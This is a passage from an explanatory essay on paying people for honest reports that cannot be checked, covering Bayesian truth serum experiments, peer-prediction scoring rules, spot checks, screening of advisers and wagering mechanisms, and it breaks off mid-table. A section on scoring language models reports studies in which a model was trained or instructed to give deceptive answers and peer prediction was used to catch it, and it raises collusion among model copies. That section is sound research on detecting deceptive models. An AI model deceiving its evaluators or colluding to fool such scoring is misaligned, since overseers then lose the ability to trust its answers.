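Weaver and Prelec then compared the serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. Both groups got 15 cents for each item they claimed. In addition, the oath group received a flat payment, and the other group was paid by the serum. On average, 52% of the oath group claimed a given invented item, compared with 21% of the serum group. The experiment had no group with neither the oath nor the serum, so it doesn't show whether the oath had any effect.

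### Does the score matter, or the promise?

In nearly all these experiments, the experimenters told the people paid by the serum that honest answers would earn them more. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that such experiments test the effect of the announcement rather than the effect of the scoring. If people believe the announcement, the experimenters don't need to compute any scores. They also can't guarantee that the announcement is true, because honesty pays best only when the others are honest and the serum's assumptions hold. Lehmann worries that people who discover this will stop trusting what researchers tell them.

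An experiment by Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, reported in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, supports this interpretation. People tossed coins and rolled dice in private and reported the results. According to Lehmann, the researchers paid extra for heads and for high rolls. Telling people that the serum rewarded honesty reduced exaggeration, and showing them their scores after each report had little further effect.

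But the serum gives people no reason to report a fair coin honestly. Your own toss gives you no information about anyone else's, so everyone should predict 50% heads. If the others are honest, heads and tails both score about zero, and the extra pay for heads makes it profitable to lie after tossing tails. If false reports make heads more common than predicted, reporting heads scores even better. So if the participants became more honest, it was probably because of what the experimenters told them.

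Weaver and Prelec's third experiment tried to separate the effect of the score from that of the promise. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or predictions, and they offered no bonus for claiming items. After each item, participants saw what each answer paid, based on the final scores from the second experiment. Over the whole survey, participants claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the second experiment's group with neither incentive and 13% in its group with the serum alone. Their false claims fell as the survey went on, and in the last quarter their rate was the lowest of the three groups, although only the difference from the group with neither incentive was statistically significant.

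Lehmann considers this the main evidence that the score itself affects behaviour, with some further support from the second experiment, where people with both incentives also made fewer false claims over time. But the third experiment was small, and its scores were fixed in advance. Although participants could learn which answers paid, their answers didn't affect anyone's score, so they weren't playing the game the theorem describes.

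Promising to reward honesty has worked better in some studies than in others. In Weaver and Prelec's last experiment, people voted on whether everyone taking part should give $4 to a public arts fund. Support was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but people were told that the serum would reward honesty. Lehmann reports that in a similar 2010 study by Barrage and Lee, support was 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with the serum. Warning people that hypothetical answers tend to be too generous worked as well as the serum.

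### Surveys without a right answer

Most surveys have no invented items, so researchers can see whether the serum changes people's answers but not whether the new answers are truer. In an earlier study, Philipp Schoenegger found that the serum changed the answers to four of seven questions on topics such as free will and torture. In 2022, Schoenegger and Verheyen repeated the test with 706 people in Britain (*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*). They registered their methods and criteria for success before collecting data.

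None of the seven questions showed a significant difference between people paid according to the serum and people paid a flat fee. The closest had a p-value of 0.007006, against a threshold of 0.007. The average effect was about three quarters of the original size. Schoenegger and Verheyen treat the result as a failed replication, but they note that their study might have missed small effects and don't conclude that the serum is useless.

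They also tested parts of the method separately. One group had a chance of a bonus for "quality" answers with no mention of the serum, and another made the predictions without a bonus. The bonus alone had no significant effect. Making the predictions changed the answers to one question, which suggests that thinking about other people's views may influence how people report their own.

In a larger test, *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected the serum to produce more agreement, but the average score, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 23.1 with the serum and 25.0 with flat pay. To show that they would keep their promise, the researchers paid another group any earned bonuses halfway through the survey. That group averaged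 22.9.

Neville and Williams suggest that people who knew someone would be scoring their answers may have tried harder to look good. The bonus, at most £1, may also have been too small to outweigh the discomfort of admitting an unpopular opinion. Or the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, many of their mostly young participants may have seen nothing wrong in saying that younger people are more productive at work. If so, less agreement could mean that people were thinking more carefully.

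*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) found that the serum made no difference to people's answers to ordinary questions about health and well-being. But when the survey preselected an answer, people paid by the serum were less likely to keep it on the well-being questions. This looks more like an effect on attention than on honesty, since nobody had much reason to lie.

These surveys show that a client can't assume announcing the serum will make people more truthful. They don't contradict the results on invented names. None of them offered money for a particular answer, so they provide little evidence about a worker like Cal, who gains by exaggerating.

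### A simpler version

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for reports that nobody can check and found the evidence that they improve accuracy "limited and generally weak". He does not yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. He sees their complexity as a major cause, because people can't respond to incentives they don't understand, and researchers who avoid explaining a payment aren't really testing it.

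Baillon's *Bayesian market* is a simpler alternative that replaces the prediction with a bet. Suppose the client prices an asset at 50 cents, and the asset pays $1 times the share of graduates who claim competence. A graduate who claims competence buys the asset, and one who claims incompetence bets against it. If the others are honest, a competent Eve expects the asset to pay 68 cents, so she buys it. An incompetent Eve expects 32 cents, so she bets against it.

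Either way, she gains 18 cents on average by being honest and loses 18 cents by lying. The client would therefore need each graduate to trade at least 111 of these assets to offset a $40 bonus for claiming competence. The client also has to choose a price between the two groups' expectations, so she needs to know roughly what those are.

Baillon and two colleagues tested a version of this market in 2022. Lehmann stresses that they explained the payments fully and didn't tell anyone that honesty pays. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could draw a marble from the chosen box as a clue if they first did an extra task. People paid through the market did this task more often than people on flat pay, but less often than people paid for guessing correctly. The market therefore gave people a reason to gather information, but nobody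 in the experiment could earn a bonus by giving a false answer.

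## Paying for agreement across many tasks

In the Bayesian market, the client still asks graduates whether they are competent, so she has to pay them more for an honest answer than they could gain from a false one. If the workers do many similar tasks, she can instead compare their answers on those tasks and pay for agreement. Abler workers earn more because their answers agree more often.

Suppose she wants to know which of several thousand photos break a website's rules. Half of them do. She has no time to look at them herself, so several workers judge each photo. Ann judges 90% of photos correctly and Ben 70%. Cal is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

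If the client paid only for matching answers, the workers could say "yes" to every photo and match every time. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, remove this temptation by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The simplest form of their rule scores Ann's answer on a photo in two steps.

1. The client picks another worker who judged the same photo, say Ben. Ann gains a point if their answers match.
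2. The client picks a second photo that only Ann judged and a third that only Ben judged. Ann loses a point if her answer on the second matches his on the third.

The answers in the second step are about different photos, so they can match only by chance. If both workers always say "yes", Ann gains a point and then loses it, so she scores zero. Her score also averages zero if either worker answers by tossing a coin, even one weighted to match the true share of bad photos.

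Now suppose both answer honestly, with accuracies p and p′. They match on a shared photo with probability

pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2p′ − 1),

and on different photos with probability ½. Ann's expected score is the difference,

½(2p − 1)(2p′ − 1).

Ann expects ½ × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16 points per photo when paired with Ben. Cal expects zero points with any peer. If a share h of the photos breaks the rules, 2h(1 − h) replaces the ½, so expected scores fall as the split between photos that break the rules and photos that don't becomes less even. With h at 80%, Ann and Ben each expect 0.10 points per photo.

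### Pay that depends on the peers

Suppose the client has a large pool of workers, a third of them like Ann, a third like Ben and a third like Cal, and picks peers at random. The average of 2p′ − 1 is then 0.4, so Ann expects 0.16 points per photo, Ben 0.08 and Cal 0. If the client pays each worker $50 plus $250 times their average score, Ann expects $90, Ben $70 and Cal $50. These are the amounts the client originally wanted to pay, and she can set them without using claims, audits or outcomes.

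Ann's expected pay depends on who else is in the pool. She would expect $130 among workers like herself, but only $50 among workers like Cal. If Ann, Ben and Cal are the only workers, Ann and Ben both expect $70, because each is the other's only useful peer. Ann's pay also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $17 over 100 photos in the mixed pool. Because a score can fall as low as −1, the client would have to raise the base from $50 to $250 under limited liability.

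In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, workers also choose how hard to try. Guessing is free, while looking at a photo properly costs something but makes workers as accurate as they can be. Suppose looking costs 5 cents and the client pays 40 cents a point. Ann expects to earn 6.4 cents per photo and Ben 3.2, so Ben stops looking. This lowers the average accuracy of Ann's peers, so her expected pay drops to 4.3 cents and she stops too. At 70 cents a point, looking is worthwhile for each of them as long as the other does it.

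Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest answers form a Nash equilibrium once the pay is high enough. The proof requires that everyone who tries is right more than half the time, which makes Cal the borderline case. The client must also choose peers and comparison photos evenly, so that no photo is safer to skip than another. If the workers treat all tasks alike, no other equilibrium pays any of them more.

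It is also an equilibrium for everyone to look carefully and then report the opposite of what they see, and this pays the same as honest reporting. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider it unnatural and risky. Everyone guessing is another equilibrium, but it pays nothing, so the client can eliminate it if some workers are sure to be honest and accurate, even if she doesn't know which ones. If 5% of peers are honest and as accurate as Ann while everyone else guesses, Ann gains 0.016 points per photo by looking. If each look costs her 5 cents, the client must pay at least $3.13 a point to make looking worthwhile.

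### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, subtracting chance agreement may no longer be enough. Suppose workers grade essays as excellent, good or poor. For each pair of grades a and b, let

Δ(a, b) = P(a, b) − P(a)P(b),

where P(a, b) is the chance that two workers give a and b to the same essay. Δ then shows how much more often this pair occurs on one essay than on two different ones. Suppose it comes out like this:

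| | Peer says "excellent" | Peer says "good" | Peer says "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker thinks "excellent" | 0.09 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
| Worker thinks "good" | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Worker thinks "poor" | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.14 |

If only identical grades count as a match, a worker adds 0.01 to her expected score by grading good essays honestly and 0.02 by calling them excellent, so she will inflate the grade.

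Shnayder and colleagues fixed this in 2016 with the *correlated agreement* mechanism, which Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) describe in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Let T(a, b) be 1 if Δ(a, b) is positive and 0 otherwise. If Ann gives an essay x, her peer gives it y, and the peer gives some other essay y′, Ann scores

T(x, y) − T(x, y′).

"Excellent" and "good" now count as a match, so good essays add 0.03 whichever of the two grades she reports. If the client knows Δ or can estimate it accurately, honesty is an equilibrium that pays at least as much as any other set of strategies, and strictly more than grading without regard to the essays. But in this example nothing stops a worker from treating "excellent" and "good" as the same grade.

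Kong and Schoenebeck's more general approach pays workers the *mutual information* between their reports, a measure of how much one report tells you about the other. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, give the formula as

Σ P(a)P(b) · f(P(a, b) / P(a)P(b)),

summed over all pairs of answers, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the reports are unrelated, every ratio is 1 and the pay is zero. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives Shannon's original measure. Choosing f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives half the sum of the absolute values of Δ, which is 0.28 for the essays. That is also what an honest worker expects under correlated agreement.

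The guarantee comes from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Ann can't make her observation more informative about Ben's report by altering it before she reports it. This is true whatever Ben does, so honesty is a dominant strategy among those that use only her own observation. However, the client has to estimate the probabilities from the reports, and the guarantee is exact only with unlimited tasks.

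Kong removed that requirement in 2020 by paying for a determinant. For yes-or-no questions it is

P(yes, yes)P(no, no) − P(yes, no)P(no, yes),

which is zero if the two workers' answers are unrelated. If Ann distorts her answers, she multiplies it by some number between −1 and 1. The client divides the shared tasks into two batches, puts the counts in place of the probabilities, and pays the product of the two results. On average this is proportional to the square of the true determinant, with no estimation error to exploit. Two tasks in each batch are enough, or as many as there are possible answers if there are more than two. Honesty is again dominant, though always saying the opposite ties with it.

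For the evenly split photos, two honest workers would each expect the following scores.

| | Ann with Ben | Two workers like Ann | Two workers like Ben | Anyone with Cal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement minus chance | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Shannon information | 0.052 | 0.222 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Determinant, four tasks | 0.0256 | 0.1024 | 0.0064 | 0 |

Only the agreement score rises linearly with a worker's accuracy, as the client needs if she wants to pay $100 times p. The other two scores favour the most accurate workers more heavily.

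### Agreeing on something else

These guarantees assume that each worker observes only one thing about each task. But Ann, Ben and Cal can all see at a glance whether a photo was taken indoors. Suppose half the photos were, and that this has nothing to do with the rules. If everyone says "yes" to indoor photos and "no" to the rest, their answers always match on the same photo and match half the time on different photos. Each worker then scores 0.5 per photo, more than two workers like Ann can score by checking the photos properly. Under the $50 and $250 scheme, the client would pay each worker $175 for answers that show only which photos were taken indoors.

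Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. In their model, a worker can observe two signals from each object. The first is informative about quality but takes effort to observe. The second takes no effort to observe, is irrelevant to quality, and is the same for every worker. In peer grading, the second signal might be an essay's length or formatting.

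Some payment rules use only the workers' reports, work for any group of three or more, and don't require the principal to know how the signals are distributed. For every such rule, there are situations in which all the workers prefer an equilibrium based on a signal they can observe without effort to the honest one. If that signal has the same statistical pattern as the one the principal wants, the principal can't tell which one the workers are reporting. The rule must then pay the same for either, and reporting the effortless signal saves the workers the effort of observing the other.

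The client can tell the difference by having someone she trusts judge some of the photos again. Such a *spot check* tests an answer, unlike the audits in earlier sections, which tested a claim of competence. She could use spot checks alone and pay a fixed sum for each unchecked answer, or she could pay for the unchecked answers by peer comparison. Gao and colleagues find that she needs more spot checks with peer comparison than without it.

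Suppose all the workers are like Ann, looking costs 5 cents, and a point is worth $1. The trusted judge is always right, and the client scores a checked answer against the judge's with the same subtraction for chance. A worker who looks expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points from a check, and one who reports "indoors" expects nothing. With spot checks alone, looking pays if the client checks a share q of the answers such that

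0.4q ≥ 0.05,

or 12.5% of them. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, because no worker's pay depends on anyone else.

With peer comparison, an unchecked answer brings 0.32 points if everyone is honest and 0.5 if everyone reports "indoors". For workers to do at least as well by being honest, the client needs

0.4q + 0.32(1 − q) − 0.05 ≥ 0.5(1 − q),

so she must check about 40% of the answers. To stop "indoors" from being an equilibrium at all, she would have to check 61%. The peer payments reward the group for staying together, so the checks have to overcome those payments as well as the cost of effort. She could reduce the peer payments, but she needs the fewest checks when she drops them altogether.

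Gao and colleagues prove that, under one condition, spot checks alone never require more checking than spot checks combined with peer comparison. The condition is that workers would do better in an equilibrium based on the free signal than in the honest one if effort were no burden and nothing were checked. Under mild conditions, the result applies to every mechanism they knew of in the class they define, including correlated agreement. Wright and Leyton-Brown had already helped to develop a peer-grading system with a similar design, which gave students a constant reward for unchecked grades, and they report that it worked well in a large class over three years.

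In their comparison, Gao and colleagues hold peer prediction to a high standard by requiring that honesty be the equilibrium everyone prefers. A client who accepts honesty as one equilibrium among several may need no checks. They also count only the checks and ignore the cost of the rewards, which suits grades and badges better than wages.

Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by De Alfaro and colleagues that keeps peer comparison but needs few checks by teachers. It arranges students in a tree. Teachers check the grades given by the students at the top, and each lower layer's grades are compared with those of the layer above. The top students have to be honest, so the next layer does too, and so on down the tree. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but every student must know which layer they are in.

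### Correcting a peer's mistakes

In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Liu, Wang and Chen (2020) instead ask workers for probabilities and score them with a proper scoring rule, using a peer's answer in place of the truth. Peers make mistakes, so the client estimates how often, then adjusts the payments to cancel the effect.

Let S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) be what a proper rule would pay for a report r if the true answer were yes or no. Let e₁ be the chance that the peer says "no" when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that the peer says "yes" when the truth is no. The *surrogate* score is

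[(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "yes", and

[(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the peer says "no".

Whatever the truth is, the average of these payments over the peer's mistakes equals the score the worker would have received if the client had known the truth. Suppose Ann thinks a photo has a 90% chance of breaking the rules, and the peer is wrong 30% of the time, whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". With the quadratic rule 2rs − r², she gets 2.34 if the peer says "yes" and loses 2.16 if the peer says "no". She thinks the peer has a 66% chance of saying "yes", so she expects 0.81, the same as when the client could see the outcome. But the gap between her two possible payments is two and a half times as large.

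The client can work out the error rates from the reports. She turns each reported probability into a yes or a no by a random draw, then counts how often a given worker, a given pair and a given trio all say "yes" to the same photo. Suppose the figures are 54%, 33% and 21.7%. Then either 60% of the photos break the rules and workers are wrong 30% of the time, or 40% break the rules and workers are wrong 70% of the time. She can tell which if she knows whether most photos break the rules. The method doesn't work if exactly half of the photos break the rules.

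Under Liu and colleagues' rule, honesty is a dominant strategy when there are enough workers and tasks, whereas in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme it is only an equilibrium. If everyone else reports the opposite of what they believe, Ann should do the same under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. Under Liu and colleagues' rule she should still be honest, because the client will detect the reversal and correct for it. This result requires each of the other workers to use the same strategy on every task. If their reports carry no information, Ann neither gains nor loses by being honest.

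This doesn't answer the objection about indoor photos. Liu and colleagues assume that the workers' signals are related only through the true answer, expressly to exclude such side information. They say that if it is present, no mechanism can guarantee honest reports without access to the truth.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 14 sets of forecasts and judgments from groups of 20 to about 3,000 people. Seven came from geopolitical and economic forecasting tournaments, and the others from quizzes on subjects such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. The correct answers were known, so they could compare each person's surrogate score with their true score. The correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 sets, for both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. The best of four other methods exceeded that correlation in at most six sets. The determinant method did so in at most two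 and correlated agreement in none, though those two were not designed to reproduce a proper score. The test shows that surrogate scores can identify able forecasters, but it doesn't show that they make people report honestly, because the people in these datasets weren't paid by them.

### Bonuses and prizes

So far the workers have cared only about their average score. But a client may prefer to give a fixed bonus to everyone whose score passes a cut-off, and students care more about letter grades than points. Zhang and colleagues show that in such cases honesty may no longer be the best strategy.

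Suppose Ann and Ben judge only two photos, and the client uses each photo as the chance comparison for the other. If both are honest, Ann has a 5.8% chance of the worst score, −1. If she always says "yes", she can never score that badly. Her average falls to zero, but a worker who would lose her job for scoring −1 might accept the lower average.

Zhang and colleagues look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any given score, which makes it optimal for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one. The client could instead turn the score into the odds of winning a single prize, but this discards most of what she has learned. When the score is plain agreement on 100 tasks, for example, using a single prize makes the outcome ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation.

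Their alternative for yes-or-no questions, *enforced agreement*, fixes in advance how many "yes" answers will count. If the target is five out of ten and Ann says "yes" to seven photos, the client changes two of those answers to "no" at random before counting matches with Ben, so saying "yes" more often no longer helps. In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, this rule combined with a cut-off bonus needed the smallest budget, and its advantage over straight-line pay was larger when the client wanted more effort.

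Sometimes workers are rewarded with the same prize they are judging each other for. Researchers who submit papers to a conference often have to review other submissions, and they care most about getting their own accepted. Conferences can stop them from marking down rivals by ensuring that a review never affects the reviewer's own chances of acceptance. But Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026) point out in *PeerBTS* that reviewers then have no reason to read the papers carefully.

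They conclude that reviews alone can't reward effort, even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium. That seems too strong, because a lottery for a few places, with odds based on Dasgupta and Ghosh's scores, would use only the reviews and could still reward careful reading. Lyon and colleagues instead ask reviewers to predict the share of other reviewers who will approve each paper. They fill most places based on the reviews and reserve a few for reviewers who score well on a version of the Bayesian truth serum. This makes honesty an equilibrium, but some places go to good reviewers who may not have written the best papers.

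### Scoring language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), for example, compares, without reference answers, how informative different models' academic reviews are.

Two models rarely write identical text, so counting exact matches doesn't work. Robertson and Koyejo show a language model two responses and ask whether they are about the same source, such as the same document to summarise. The score applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction to text. It is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises minus the share of mismatched pairs it wrongly accepts. If the model recognises 80% of same-source pairs and accepts 30% of mismatched ones, the score is 0.5.

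Robertson and Koyejo tested how well the method separates faithful responses from problematic ones when someone has altered the text to fool the evaluator. The chance that a faithful pair scored higher than a problematic one was 0.70 to 0.77 for their method and 0.54 to 0.67 for models asked to judge quality directly, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. They acknowledge that the method can fail if the responses share useless material, as with the indoor photos.

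Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small "expert" model to score larger ones. The expert estimates how likely one model's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another model's answer to the same question. The second model scores

ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If the expert's estimates are right, the average of this score is Shannon's mutual information. The expert works out what each signal implies about a peer, which Miller and colleagues left to the principal.

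In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had instructed to deceive. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs to prefer the high-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Having a judge model with 7 billion parameters rate the answers worked less well.

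Peer prediction separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored, and it still worked when those models were over 100 times the expert's size. Models asked to judge answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction used about twice as much computing as a judge. It took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor for 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for a judge.

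Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a model that deceives alone, and leave collusion largely to future work. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes even without colluding, and a shared mistake can help the expert predict the other answers just as a shared truth does. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* uses the determinant score with evaluators built from different base models, which may share fewer mistakes.

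## Leading the less able to stay out

Under the photo scheme, Cal gets a base payment of $50 for answers that are no better than guesses. The client can avoid paying for guesses by letting workers decline the job and setting the pay so that only able workers want it. She then doesn't have to ask anyone for a number, because each worker's choice shows whether he thinks his ability is above a cutoff.

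If the client will see the outcome, a single bet is enough to keep less able workers out. Suppose a worker wins an amount a if the job succeeds and loses f if it fails. A worker of competence p expects pa − (1 − p)f, which is positive only when p is above f/(a + f). This is why the earlier bet, which won $40 or lost $60, had a cutoff of 0.6. A proper scoring rule is a menu of many such bets, one for each report, while here the worker only chooses whether to take one bet.

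### Passing when only peers can judge

*Dwelling on the Negative* (Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) shows how to lead less able workers to stay out when the client can't check the answers. The client asks workers which of two objects, such as two essays, ranks higher. Each worker privately knows his accuracy q, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Judging properly takes effort C, while guessing takes none and is right half the time. A worker who takes part gets a reward for agreeing with a peer and pays a fine for disagreeing, while one who passes gets nothing.

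Let the reward and the fine both be t, and let m be the average accuracy of the workers who take part. The chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement is (2q − 1)(2m − 1), so a worker who makes the effort expects a profit of

t(2q − 1)(2m − 1) − C.

The expected gain from working rises with q, so if it is zero at some cutoff, everyone above the cutoff gains by working and everyone below would lose. Guessing earns zero on average because the reward and the fine cancel out. A fine slightly larger than the reward makes passing strictly better than guessing.

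Suppose accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and the client wants a cutoff of 0.8. The workers who take part then have an average accuracy of 0.9, so she needs t × 0.6 × 0.8 = C, which gives t = 2.08C. If C is $1, Ann agrees with her peer 82% of the time and expects $1.33 for $1 of effort. Ben would agree 66% of the time and expect $0.67, so he stays out, and so does Cal.

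The average participant is as accurate as Ann, so the client pays $1.33 per participant. The client would pay no less if she already knew who was above the cutoff, because she would still have to pay them enough to prefer working to guessing or passing. Witkowski and colleagues therefore say that perfect screening "comes for free".

Fines keep the client's costs low. Suppose the client can't use them but knows who qualifies and admits only those workers. A worker who guesses then collects the reward half the time. For a worker at 0.8, effort raises the chance of agreement only from 50% to 74%, so the reward must be at least C/0.24, or $4.17. The average participant then costs the client $3.42. The figures for other cutoffs are as follows.

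| Cutoff | Reward and fine | Share of workers who take part | Cost per participant | Cost without fines, if the client knows who qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $8.33 | 80% | $3.00 | $11.33 |
| 0.8 | $2.08 | 40% | $1.33 | $3.42 |
| 0.9 | $1.39 | 20% | $1.13 | $2.51 |

A client who can't use fines or tell who qualifies could pay people to pass. Adding $2.08 to every payment gives $2.08 for passing, $4.17 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. The workers' choices don't change, but the client's spending per applicant rises from 53 cents to $2.62. She would also attract people who apply only to collect the payment for passing.

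The scheme has other equilibria. If everyone else passes, a worker who takes part has no peer to agree with and earns nothing for the effort, so everyone passing is also an equilibrium. The client can remove this equilibrium by always using a peer whose accuracy she knows, since each worker's choice then doesn't depend on what the others do. Without such a peer, as with other payments for agreement, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone takes part, names the left-hand object every time and collects the reward without looking.

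### Screening people who claim to know

A bet on a worker's own success keeps Cal out because he is likely to fail whatever he says. It is harder to screen an adviser who claims to know the chance of an outside event, because an ignorant adviser can make the same forecast as an informed one.

A contract in *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) shows how serious this is. With a unit of $100, it gives an adviser who knows the true probability an average profit of at least $10, whatever that probability is. An adviser who forecasts 90% gets $111 if the event happens and pays $59 if it doesn't. One who forecasts 10% pays $59 if it happens and gets $111 if it doesn't. An adviser who knows nothing can toss a coin to choose between these forecasts and expect a profit of (111 − 59)/2 = $26, whether or not the event happens.

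They prove that the same problem arises with any contract that has bounded payments and that informed advisers would accept whatever the true probability, even if the client observes a long series of events. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, restate the result for advisers who have a best guess. An ignorant adviser who puts the chance at 40% values the contract as much as one who knows that it is 40%, so a contract that attracts the informed adviser also attracts the ignorant one.

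In *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (2011), Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues avoid this result by restricting what an informed adviser might know. Suppose a supplier delivers on time either 90% or 10% of the time. The client considers the two rates equally likely, but an informed adviser knows which is true. The client offers $20 for correctly predicting whether the next delivery will be on time and charges $80 for a wrong prediction. The informed adviser expects to earn 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = $10. An ignorant one is right half the time and expects to lose $30, so he declines.

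This works because only an ignorant adviser would put the chance at 50%. If some suppliers were on time exactly half the time, an adviser who knew that the client's supplier was one of them would also expect to lose $30. To attract him, the client would have to pay enough to attract ignorant advisers as well, but he would only confirm her own estimate of 50%. Babaioff and colleagues argue that she needs to attract only advisers whose knowledge is valuable for her decision, and that she can then screen out the rest.

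An adviser may also be useful because he knows how to find things out. In an example from Whitmeyer and Zhang, one of two outcomes has a 75% chance of occurring, and an expert can run a study that identifies the likelier one 75% of the time. The client pays a fixed fee, asks which outcome is less likely, and charges a penalty if that outcome occurs. Suppose the study costs $40, the fee is $370 and the penalty is $800. If both outcomes look equally likely at first, the study lowers the risk of the penalty from 50% to 37.5%, which cuts the expected penalty from $400 to $300. The expert then expects to make 370 − 300 − 40 = $30, while someone who can't run the study expects to lose $30.

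The study's value to the expert depends on the penalty, which must exceed $320 for the study to save him more than it costs. The contract also doesn't deter every ignorant adviser. One who thinks that one outcome has a 60% chance expects to gain $50, so he accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert will fail to deter ignorant advisers who hold certain beliefs.

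A second adviser can help too. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) proposes paying each adviser the difference between his quadratic score and his rival's, plus a small bonus. An adviser who knows the true probability can't expect a lower score than his rival's, so he gains at least the bonus on average. Suppose an ignorant adviser thinks the probability is either 30% or 70%, and fears that his rival knows which. His safest forecast is 50%, which costs him $4 on average under a $100 score. A $2 bonus doesn't cover that loss, so he stays out, while an informed adviser still takes part. This works only if the ignorant adviser believes that his rival may be informed. Two ignorant advisers who agree on the same forecast both collect the bonus.

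### Stakes as statements of confidence

A worker can also show confidence by choosing how much to risk. The quadratic score 2rs − r² already works this way, because a higher report puts more money at risk.

In the mechanism of Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, people choose both a forecast and a stake, and the client contributes nothing. If person i stakes mᵢ and earns a proper score Sᵢ between 0 and 1, the payout is

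mᵢ(1 + Sᵢ − S̄),

where S̄ is everyone's average score, weighted by their stakes. People who score above average take money from those who score below it.

Suppose Ann thinks a delivery has a 90% chance of being on time, Cal thinks 50%, and each stakes $100. Under the symmetric quadratic score, Ann wins $12 from Cal if the delivery is on time and loses $28 to him if it is late. Ann expects to gain 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 28 = $8 based on her estimate. Cal also expects to gain $8 based on his.

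People who bet against each other can't both be right, so willingness to bet doesn't separate the informed from the ignorant. Lambert and colleagues prove that anyone who reports honestly expects, by their own beliefs, at least to break even. They point out that if people shared the same starting beliefs and reasoned perfectly, nobody would bet, because each would see the other's eagerness as a warning. Their later paper, *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), states that the mechanism is for people whose beliefs don't respond to what others do.

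The size of the stake isn't a precise measure of confidence either. If Cal keeps his stake at $100 and Ann stakes m dollars, she expects to gain 16m/(m + 100) dollars. This rises with her stake, from $8 at $100 to $12 at $300, so she should stake everything she has. She should do the same if she were only 60% sure, as long as Cal still said 50%. Her stake then depends on her budget, and the client learns her confidence from her forecast. Lambert and colleagues assume that people set their stakes before choosing a forecast, though they note that a more confident person may want to stake more.

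The mechanism also ensures that nobody can gain by splitting a stake between false accounts or lose more than they staked. Lambert and colleagues prove that this payout formula, with a score that may depend on the total amount staked, is essentially the only one that balances the budget, treats everyone alike, rewards honesty, resists false accounts and never lets one person's improved forecast benefit another. Its drawback is that nobody can more than double their money, however unlikely the event they predicted.

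Psychologists have measured confidence by asking people to make a judgment and then bet on whether it was right. People who particularly dislike losing may bet little even when they are confident, a weakness of this method that Fleming and Dolan (2010) examined in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*. In experiments in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!*, bets roughly followed confidence, but people also bet more after a run of losses, even though their stated confidence didn't rise. A client who infers confidence from a worker's stake may therefore also be measuring the worker's attitude to money.

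### Payment for skipping

Workers can also skip individual questions. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, want workers on labelling platforms to answer only when their chance of being right is above some threshold T. The client hides among the rest a few questions whose answers she knows, and bases the pay on those. In one example, with T at ½ and three hidden questions, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. A skipped question leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

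In general, a correct answer multiplies the reward by 1/T. A worker with a chance p of being right therefore multiplies his expected reward by p/T if he answers and leaves it unchanged if he skips. Answering is better exactly when p is above T.

On yes-or-no questions a guess is right half the time, so T has to be above ½. Suppose the client sets T at 0.75, hides three questions and pays at most $1. If each worker has the same confidence in all of their answers, their expected pay is as follows.

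| | Answers all three | Skips all three |
|---|---|---|
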